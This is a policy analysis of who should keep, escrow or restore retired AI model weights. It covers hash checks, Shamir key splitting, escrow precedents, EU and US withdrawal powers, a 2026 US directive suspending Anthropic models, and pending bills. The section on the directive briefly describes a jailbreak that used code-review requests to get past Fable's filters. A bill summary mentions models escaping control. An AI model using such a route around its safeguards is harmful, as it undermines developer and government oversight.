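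Other rules and proposals also treat storage as a source of danger. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a definition of catastrophic risk, in line with California's SB 53, that covers serious harm from a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. A company that had wanted to delete a model could reasonably object to being blamed for its theft. The law could hold the company responsible for protecting the copy carelessly, but not for having kept it. If an escrow agent held the copy, the law would also have to divide responsibility between the agent and the developer.

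### Four ways to hold the copies

Who should hold the copies depends partly on whom people trust least. An attacker wants to steal the model, a dishonest developer wants to hide or destroy it, and an overreaching government wants to use it without permission.

| Arrangement | What an attacker could do | What a dishonest developer could do | What an overreaching government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
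| The developer keeps everything | Break into the developer | Delete, alter or swap the copy | Demand the copy, though the developer could go to court |
| The developer keeps the copy and a regulator holds its hash | Break into the developer; the hash alone is useless | Delete the copy, but not swap it unnoticed | Demand the copy, as above |
| A third party holds an encrypted copy and several holders share the key | Steal the file and enough shares of the key, or find another copy | Deposit the wrong file | Put pressure on enough of the holders |
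| A government holds the weights | Break into one archive with many companies' models | Deposit the wrong file | Run, copy or retrain the model in secret |

Registering a hash takes little effort and creates no new copy to steal. But a dishonest developer could register a harmless model and sell a different one. To catch this, an inspector would have to give the registered model and the live product the same prompts and compare their answers, or use hardware that reports the hash of the model it is running.

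The developer could also delete the file and hope that nobody asked for it. To deter this, an inspector could prepare 120 checks on the day of registration. For each check, the inspector would choose a secret random number, put it in front of the file and hash the two together. Once a month for ten years, the regulator would reveal one of the numbers and ask for the resulting hash. The developer could answer correctly only if it still had access to the whole file. A developer that deleted the file would soon fail a check, but the file would still be gone, so the penalty would have to be larger than whatever the developer might gain by destroying the evidence.

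An escrow agent with an encrypted copy prevents this kind of loss. The agent can't open the file, so although it can check that the file is unchanged, it can't tell whether the developer deposited the right model. To check that, an inspector would have to test the file on the developer's premises and then watch staff encrypt it.

The hardest of these choices is whether a government should hold the weights. RAND expects companies to need help from the national security community to reach SL5, so a government vault might offer the best protection against foreign spies. But RAND also lists US intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A government could also use the models for surveillance or hacking, and the developer might never find out. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns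 that tighter controls on advanced AI could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. A government archive would add to that danger.

For most models, the second arrangement is probably enough while the model is in service, because the developer has to keep working copies anyway. When the developer retires the model, it could deposit an encrypted copy and delete its working copies. There would then be no readable copy until enough keyholders agreed to open the archive.

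### Splitting a key among five holders

The usual way to split a key is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose any three of five holders should be able to open the copy. A real key might have 256 bits, but a small one, 42, is enough to show how the method works. The person who splits it chooses two random numbers, here 17 and 5, and uses them to define a curve:

$$f(x)=42+17x+5x^2 \pmod{97}$$

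The last part means that only the remainder after division by 97 counts. Each holder receives the height of the curve at a different point:

| Holder | Point | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 64 |
| Regulator | 2 | 96 |
| Escrow company | 3 | 41 |
| University | 4 | 93 |
| Court | 5 | 58 |

The key is the height of the curve at point 0. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can calculate the key. For the developer, regulator and escrow company, the calculation is

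$$f(0)=3\times 64-3\times 96+41=-55\equiv 42 \pmod{97}$$

because −55 + 97 = 42. If the developer and the regulator refuse to cooperate, the other three can use

$$f(0)=10\times 41-15\times 93+6\times 58=-637\equiv 42 \pmod{97}$$

Two holders together learn nothing about the key. For every possible key from 0 to 96, exactly one curve passes through it and their two points, so they can't rule out any key.

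If each of the five holders had a 5% chance of having its share stolen over ten years, and these chances were independent, the chance of thieves obtaining three or more shares would be about 0.12%. If each holder also had a 5% chance of mislaying its share, the chance of losing the archive because three or more had done so would be equally small. But the chances may not be independent. If all five holders use the same software to store their shares, one flaw could expose all the shares.

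The choice of holders also determines how well the copies are protected from the state. In this example the regulator and the court are both part of the state, so a government that controlled both would need only one more share, which it might get by threatening the university's funding. Giving two of the shares to institutions abroad would make this harder, and the encrypted file could still stay in the country.

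Whoever splits the key has all of it for a short time, and so does the machine that reassembles it. RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, in which a sealed part of a chip decrypts and runs the model without letting the machine's owner read the weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology unready for production use on AI chips. An archive that relied on it would need an independent test of the hardware, and the holders would have to encrypt the copy with a new key after each inspection.

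### Earlier escrow schemes

Companies have used software escrow for decades. A bank that relies on a small supplier's program may have the supplier deposit its source code with an escrow agent, who releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Deposits can be incomplete or out of date, so escrow agents offer to test whether engineers can build a working program from them. Escrowed models would need similar tests, but the regulator would have to require them, because no customer has the bank's business reason to pay for testing a model kept for investigators. Software escrow also differs from model escrow in that releasing the supplier's code to the bank creates little danger for anyone else.

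Some US states require manufacturers of voting machines to put their software in escrow. North Carolina adopted such a law in 2005, after machines in one county lost more than 4,400 votes the year before. The manufacturer Diebold objected that it couldn't deposit code that belonged to other companies, such as Microsoft's Windows, and withdrew from the state rather than comply. An AI company that builds on another company's model or software could raise the same objection. Voting machines are a less helpful comparison for how escrowed models would be inspected, because experts can read source code line by line but usually have to run a model to learn what it does. Officials also approve a particular version of a voting system before an election, while some AI models change every few hours.

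In 2015 the US futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed something closer to a retention duty. Its Regulation AT would have required certain automated trading firms to keep their source code and let the regulator and the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena. Firms protested that the code was their most valuable secret. In 2016 the CFTC proposed requiring either a subpoena or a vote of its commissioners before staff could demand the code. One commissioner, Christopher Giancarlo, still objected, partly because the agency had an imperfect record of protecting confidential information. The CFTC abandoned the plan in 2020.

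This suggests that AI companies would fight a rule that let officials see their weights without a court's approval. But trading firms would have kept their own code under the CFTC's plan, so it is a precedent for access rather than escrow. The public interest also differs, because a stolen model could harm people who have no connection with the developer, whereas stolen trading code mainly harms its owner. The EU has already gone further than the CFTC proposed, since the European Commission can demand access to weights.

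The debate over encryption keys is a warning about the risks of escrow. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while two federal agencies each held half of every key. In 1997 Hal Abelson and ten other computer scientists reviewed this and similar schemes in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They argued that a secret way to open encrypted messages creates new weaknesses, that insiders can abuse it, and that a large collection of keys attracts attackers. The system would also have been extremely complex, because officials wanted access to anyone's messages within two hours, at any time of day.

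Abelson and a larger group returned to the subject in 2015 with *Keys Under Doormats*. By then, many services discarded each key right after using it, so that a key stolen later would not expose old messages. Guaranteeing police access would have required those services to stop discarding keys. The group also cited a case in Greece, where intruders used a phone network's built-in wiretapping functions to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred others.

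Model escrow would avoid much of the complexity of escrowing message keys, because it would involve perhaps a few hundred keys rather than hundreds of millions, and the holders could take several days to open a copy and could tell the developer about it. Insiders could still misuse their access, and the escrow would still attract attackers. A theft could also do more harm, because a stolen model could be used against anyone, while a stolen message key exposes one person's conversations. The 2015 argument for discarding keys also resembles the case for deleting weights.

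### Proposals for registration and deposit

As of December 2026, neither EU law nor US federal law requires developers to put model weights in escrow or deposit them with a government.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries of the most advanced models. Before releasing a model, a developer would report its size, training data, computing power, test results and security measures, and then confirm or update the entry twice a year. Companies that used such models would have to check that the models were registered. The registry would not hold the weights, so it would be much less attractive to thieves than one that did. It would match the second arrangement in the table if each entry also included a hash of the model file and the developer had to keep that file.

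In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the government obtain model weights. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. According to Congress Docket, they would have to provide the model's code, training data and weights on request, and nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter. The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

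The bill would give the government access to models without creating an archive of them. The Department of Energy could request weights and acquire copies during testing, but that power wouldn't require companies to keep every version they replace. The department runs laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has more experience protecting secrets than most regulators. Even so, a collection of the most capable American models would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

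The most explicit proposal for outside storage, in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, is a data trust that would ask its licensees for encrypted checkpoints. It would cover only developers that used the trust's data.

### When a company fails

A bankrupt AI company's weights may be among its most valuable assets. Whoever winds up the business normally has to raise as much money as possible for creditors, and might sell the weights to the highest bidder. If nobody wants them, the company may stop paying for storage and the cloud provider may delete the files. Commitment 6 would add another reason to delete the weights, because deletion would end the expense of protecting them.

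Sensitive files can be sold when a company goes bankrupt, as happened with the genetic testing company 23andMe. After it sought bankruptcy protection in March 2025, several states objected to the sale of its customers' genetic data. A court approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit organisation led by the company's co-founder, and the non-profit promised to follow the existing privacy policy. If an AI company went bankrupt, the bidders for its weights might include a foreign competitor or a firm with poor security.

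US bankruptcy law offers a partial model for protecting copies when the company holding them fails. Customers who have licensed software can often keep using it after the supplier fails, and can enforce an escrow agreement that goes with the licence. But investigators and the public have no licence to rely on. The Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Midlantic* may be more useful to them. The trustee of a bankrupt company wanted to abandon sites where the company had left waste oil contaminated with toxic chemicals. The court ruled that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from an identified hazard. A law that required secure storage of dangerous models might bind a trustee in the same way, though no court has decided this.

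Such a law would still need someone to pay and someone to take over the files. The regulator could use the storage fee it collected when the developer released the model, but the fee would have to cover more than the disks, because guarding a dangerous model costs more than storing it. If the developer had deposited an encrypted copy, four of the five keyholders would remain after the developer collapsed, and any three could open the archive. The law could also require anyone who buys the weights to take on the retention and security duties, and let the regulator block a sale to a buyer that couldn't meet them.

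## Who could order a return to an earlier version

If a developer still has an old model, or a group of keyholders can open an archived copy, the developer usually decides whether to put it back into service, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o. An outside authority matters when the developer doesn't want to go back, or disagrees with the government about which version is safe. In the EU and the United States, several authorities can already make a company stop offering a model, but it is much less clear whether any of them can choose the version that replaces it.

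### Four different orders

An authority worried about a model could order its developer to stop offering it, restore a particular earlier version, preserve a copy or destroy every copy. Each order does something the others don't. For example, a company ordered to stop offering version 5 could still delete it, so an investigator who wants to test that version also needs a preservation order.

| Who decides | Stop using a model | Restore a named earlier one | Preserve a copy | Destroy it |
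|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, on its own servers | Yes, if it kept a working version | Yes | Yes, unless a law or order forbids it |
| Deployer | Yes, in its own business | Only if the provider still offers it or the deployer has a copy | Its own prompts, logs and agent memory | The same material |
| Regulator | Yes, under the EU's AI Act and US export law | No express power under either | The EU's AI Office, for systems it supervises | EU data protection authorities; the FTC, through settlements |
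| Court | Yes, by injunction | Perhaps, to enforce a contract | Yes | Yes, for example in copyright cases |

Courts probably come closest to having the power to order a return to an earlier version. US judges can grant a preliminary injunction to keep things as they were before a dispute began. If a bank had paid for two years' access to a named model and the provider withdrew it after six months, the bank could ask a judge to make the provider restore it until the case was over. The judge might refuse, since courts prefer to award money where money is enough and don't like supervising a complicated service. An order would protect only the bank's contract, and the judge would have little basis for deciding which version was safest for everyone else.

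Regulators in some other industries do choose software versions. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued an emergency directive on a flight-control computer in Airbus A320-family jets after one plane had pitched down without a pilot command. Airlines had to replace the affected version before the next flight. For most of the roughly 6,000 aircraft, this meant reinstalling the previous software. The order was practical because the earlier version still existed and was already certified, and because Airbus had identified the remedy.

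American car safety law gives the regulator less control. The regulator can order a recall, but the manufacturer decides whether to repair the car, replace it or refund the price. Current AI law is closer to this, because an authority can declare a model unacceptable but the company decides what to offer instead.

### What EU authorities can require

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting a system back from those who already have it or disabling it.

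None of these terms covers bringing back an older model. The Commission might argue that a return to the previous version is one way to reduce the risk. The provider could reply that a new filter would work as well, and Article 93 does not clearly let the Commission choose between the two.

A binding rollback could more easily come from negotiation. Before requesting measures, the European Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. For example, a company might offer to move European users to its previous model for six months while it repaired the new one. If it broke that promise, the Commission could reopen the case under Regulation 2026/1755, which also lets its inspectors demand access to weights.

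Article 5(3) of that regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of an infringement, which means that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. If a provider released a model without the required risk assessment, and within days users were getting it to help with attacks on hospitals, the Commission could act before finishing an investigation.

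If the provider had done every assessment properly and the model still proved dangerous, the interim power would be harder to use. The Commission would have to argue that the danger itself showed that the provider had failed to reduce systemic risks, as the Act also requires. The provider might also challenge the power itself, because the two AI Act articles cited as the regulation's legal basis concern evaluations and fines. The regulation gives a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, but Article 5(3) sets no such period for interim measures and no limit on how long they last. The phrase "interim measures" is broad enough that the Commission could try to use it to order a return to an earlier version, but no court has tested this.

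Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have also agreed to act without waiting for an order. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory proceeds with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections, and reassess the risks before continuing. The company makes this judgment itself. Returning to the previous model would be an obvious way to comply, since the company has already assessed it, though that assessment may not have covered the new danger.

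Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, must correct the system if it breaks the rules, or withdraw, disable or recall it. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the national authority. The authority can give the provider at most 15 working days to correct the system or take it off the market, and can ban the system if the provider does nothing. Most duties specific to high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later.

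The deadline could have much the same effect as a rollback order. If an April update made a recruitment system mark down older applicants, the provider could repair the April version or restore the March one. But if the authority allowed only five days, restoring the March version might be the only way to keep the system in service. A provider that had deleted it would have to choose between a rushed repair and a shutdown.

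### The US directive of June 2026

The US government has used export controls to take models out of service. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic a directive covering the company's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic did not try to separate its users by nationality, and disabled both models for everyone that night.

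The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Fable's filters are meant to stop ordinary users from using the underlying model's skill at finding weaknesses in software. The Commerce Department, which issued the directive, feared that hostile users would get past those filters.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the standard. Officials had described the jailbreak but had given the company no written evidence. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company found other public models could also discover. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic's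 approach was to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult and to watch for them. For that purpose, it had begun to require 30-day retention of Fable customers' data, which some customers disliked.

The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model. It wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Some of the legal criticism was about the use of export law. Greenberg Traurig's note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Export controls regulate who may receive a product and include no procedure for deciding whether it is safe enough for the public. Their main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts decisions made under it from the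 usual rules on judicial review, so a company has few ways to contest the government's evidence in court. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order of the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Others suspected a political motive for the June directive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the administration, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or reflected an extreme view of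 national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought instead that Anthropic had invited the directive by advertising its product as if it were a weapon.

The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late June it let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 1 July Fable 5 was back in service worldwide. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to assign research teams to government priorities. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to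 them.

### Why this was a withdrawal

During those 19 days, Anthropic's customers could still use its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The directive did not name Opus 4.8 or require Anthropic to offer any model, though to users the result resembled a rollback. Opus 4.8 was already in service, so nobody had to fetch weights from an archive, rebuild old software or ask whether an earlier version had the same weakness. Each customer decided whether to switch to it, go to a competitor or wait.

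The outcome could have been worse if Anthropic had kept only its newest models running. The directive would have had the same legal effect, but customers would have had no older Anthropic model to switch to. A duty to store old weights would not have helped them that evening. They would have needed a version on standby, or one the company could restart within a few days.

Even with Opus 4.8 available, switching was not always simple. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model might depend on Fable without realising it, because the calls could come from a sales tool, a coding environment or an agent. Before switching, a company had to check whether its contracts, data rules and industry regulations allowed the change, and whether it needed to test the substitute first. The firm advised its clients to record when they suspended access and which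 model they used instead. Anyone investigating a mistake from that June would need this record to know which model had made it.

### The proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would give the government a clearer power to block a model, but none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them and finds that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. Anthropic also circulated its own draft, which would involve a judge much earlier than those proposals would.

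| Proposal | Stage | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, revised in November | In the July text, the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline released in November | Government evaluators work inside companies, and the regulator can block dangerous models |
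| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October; the company said it would revise it | The Commerce Department asks a judge to block the release |

The most detailed of these powers is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House in July. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, its release of the model or its internal use of it. The Secretary could do so only if there were a present or impending risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to contribute to that risk by helping with a weapon, by attacking computers or committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

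The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without a technical assessment, and can skip the usual notice to the developer if the danger is too immediate. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary must present the evidence and prove that it is adequate. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue beyond that, the Secretary must issue a final order with written factual findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings.

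If this bill had been law on 12 June and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the next day, the Secretary would have had until 13 July to decide. No court could have reviewed the provisional order before a final order, except on constitutional grounds. Since Fable was back by 1 July, the government could have carried out the entire shutdown without a judge reviewing the facts. But Anthropic would have received written reasons and, at the hearing, the evidence. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

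The federal district court in Washington could review a final order and would set it aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary could influence which version came next but could not simply name it. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any available remedy. An order could therefore allow the developer to resume service after returning its users to the previous model. The developer could still propose something else, and the Secretary would have to lift the order if the danger had passed.

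Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover every model made by modifying the weights of the one it names. If version 5 was made by further training version 4, an order against version 4 would also stop version 5, while an order against version 5 would leave version 4 available as a fallback. Officials would need a working copy of version 4 to find out whether it has the same fault, and if it does, the Secretary would have to name it too.

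The July text does not require developers to keep that copy. The largest developers would have to keep independent assessment reports and the material behind them for at least five years, and audit reports for as long as a model is in use plus five years. The bill also lets the regulator order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which may be impossible if the developer has since replaced and deleted the model. Its emergency orders cover development, release and internal use, but not storage. A developer under such an order could therefore delete the model that prompted it, unless another law or a court prevented the deletion.

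In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee. Representative Lori Trahan, its other lead sponsor, has since revised it. According to Transformer, the revision sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July text, would not override stronger state laws.

Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval to release a model, so it would have to persuade the regulator before the public depended on the model, whereas under FRONTIER the government has to find the danger and act. The regulator would also have a list of approved models from which a company could choose a fallback. That list would be useful only if the approved models still existed. For a product that changes every few hours, the regulator would also have to decide which updates needed a new approval. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*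 (2026), Schiff also favoured independent monitors inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced the outline on 19 November. Transformer reports that the regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow, but that most measures would take 18 months to start. On-site evaluators could learn which old versions a company has and whether they still run, so their advice on a fallback would be better informed than an outsider's. But without a further rule, neither approval before release nor on-site evaluators would oblige a company to keep the versions it replaces.

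According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. They therefore do not fill this gap.

### Speed, and who should have to agree

Supporters of a fast emergency power argue that a government would be far too slow if it had to win a lawsuit before acting. They say a dangerous model can do harm within hours, and that its developer loses money by withdrawing it and may know things about it that officials don't.

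Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a model, as Neely (2026) explains in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. The thresholds would again be 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Requiring a judge could address the opposing concern by making it harder for officials to act on a rumour or a grudge. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after other safety advocates reacted angrily, the company said it would change the draft.

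Requiring a judge's approval would not necessarily be slow. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the emergency is serious enough, and the order normally expires after 14 days. An agency with a clear demonstration that a model was dangerous could probably get one the same day. The more important disagreement is over how much officials should have to prove when the evidence is uncertain. People who think a catastrophe is plausible want the government to be able to act before it can prove much, while those who think the June directive rested on a few minor software flaws want officials to prove more first.

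The law's definition of the danger would matter as much as who applies it. Anthropic defended Fable partly by pointing out that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. FRONTIER's July text excludes information that people can get elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model. A comparison with a competitor's model would not be enough for this exclusion to apply.

Letting a government choose the replacement would create a further risk of political misuse. It might choose an older version that criticised officials less, and give a safety reason. Users notice when a model is stopped, but many would see only that the answers had changed if it were replaced. In the United States, this could lead to a free speech dispute, and FRONTIER would leave constitutional claims open. The bill would also make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president,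 to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop the government from using export controls for that purpose, but perhaps not for a different national security reason.

The strongest argument for a rollback order is that withdrawing a model without a replacement can hurt people who rely on it. Hospitals and emergency services may prefer last month's version to none. FRONTIER partly addresses this by letting the Secretary restrict a model only for certain users, uses or channels, so an order could cut off the general public and leave a supervised hospital service running. That works when the danger comes from malicious users but not when it comes from the model itself.

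Each developer could register an earlier version of each major model as a fallback, with its hash, its test results and the date of its last successful trial. In an emergency, the authority could order the developer to stop the current version and offer the registered one, if a quick test found no sign of the same fault. The authority could act quickly because officials would not have to assess an unfamiliar archive, and it could not pick the version it preferred because the developer would have chosen the fallback before the dispute. The order would need an expiry date and would have to state whether agents keep the memories they formed under the newer model.

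### Who is responsible for a restored version

Suppose an authority orders a developer to replace version 5 of a model, which helps intruders break into networks, with version 4, which sometimes misses dangerous drug combinations. A hospital switches to version 4 and a patient is harmed. The developer can argue that it had retired version 4 because of this flaw, and the authority can argue that its order prevented a larger disaster.

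The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, which partly protects a developer that restores an older model. A manufacturer also isn't liable if the defect results from compliance with legal requirements. A developer ordered specifically to restore version 4 could try to rely on this defence. The defence would be weaker if the authority had told the developer only to make its service safe and the developer had chosen version 4 itself, or if the developer could have warned the hospital about the medicines and didn't.

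In the United States, the patient would probably struggle to sue the federal government, which is immune from most claims about policy choices. Whether the developer could use the order as a defence would depend on state law and on how much choice the order left it. The July text of FRONTIER protects the licensed organisations that assess models from most lawsuits, but its section on emergency orders gives no such protection to a developer that obeys one. According to Transformer, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so the same question would arise under that act.

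It would be reasonable to hold whoever chooses the version responsible for that choice. A developer that picks its own fallback should answer for it, as it would for any other release. If an authority insists on a particular version after the developer has warned in writing of a specific fault, the public should pay for the harm that fault causes. This would give developers a reason to disclose what they know, and officials a reason to listen. The deployer would remain responsible for its own work, such as checking that the hospital's instructions to staff still suit the older model. Without some rule of this kind, a developer might refuse to cooperate or switch the service off to avoid liability for bad medical advice.

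### Public weights and foreign developers

All these powers depend on someone controlling the service. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an authority can order the developer to remove the download page and cloud companies to stop offering the model, but the copies on other people's machines will keep working. FRONTIER would bind anyone who knows of an order and acts together with the developer. It would probably not cover a stranger who had already downloaded the model and runs it alone.

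Public weights make voluntary returns easier, however. If the latest open model works badly, a company can go back to an older one without anyone's permission, provided it kept the file and the software. An authority might achieve more by warning users about the fault and naming a version without it than by sending orders to a developer that can no longer enforce them.

An authority's power over a foreign developer depends mainly on what the company wants from the country. The EU can keep a Chinese or American model off its market and fine a provider that has business there. If the company would rather leave than restore an older version, the Commission cannot run that version itself unless someone in Europe has a usable copy. The June directive cut off British and European users along with everyone else, and no European authority could have ordered Anthropic to restore Fable 5 in defiance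 of American law. A European hospital that wants protection against such a directive needs a fallback that it, or someone else outside the American government's reach, can run.
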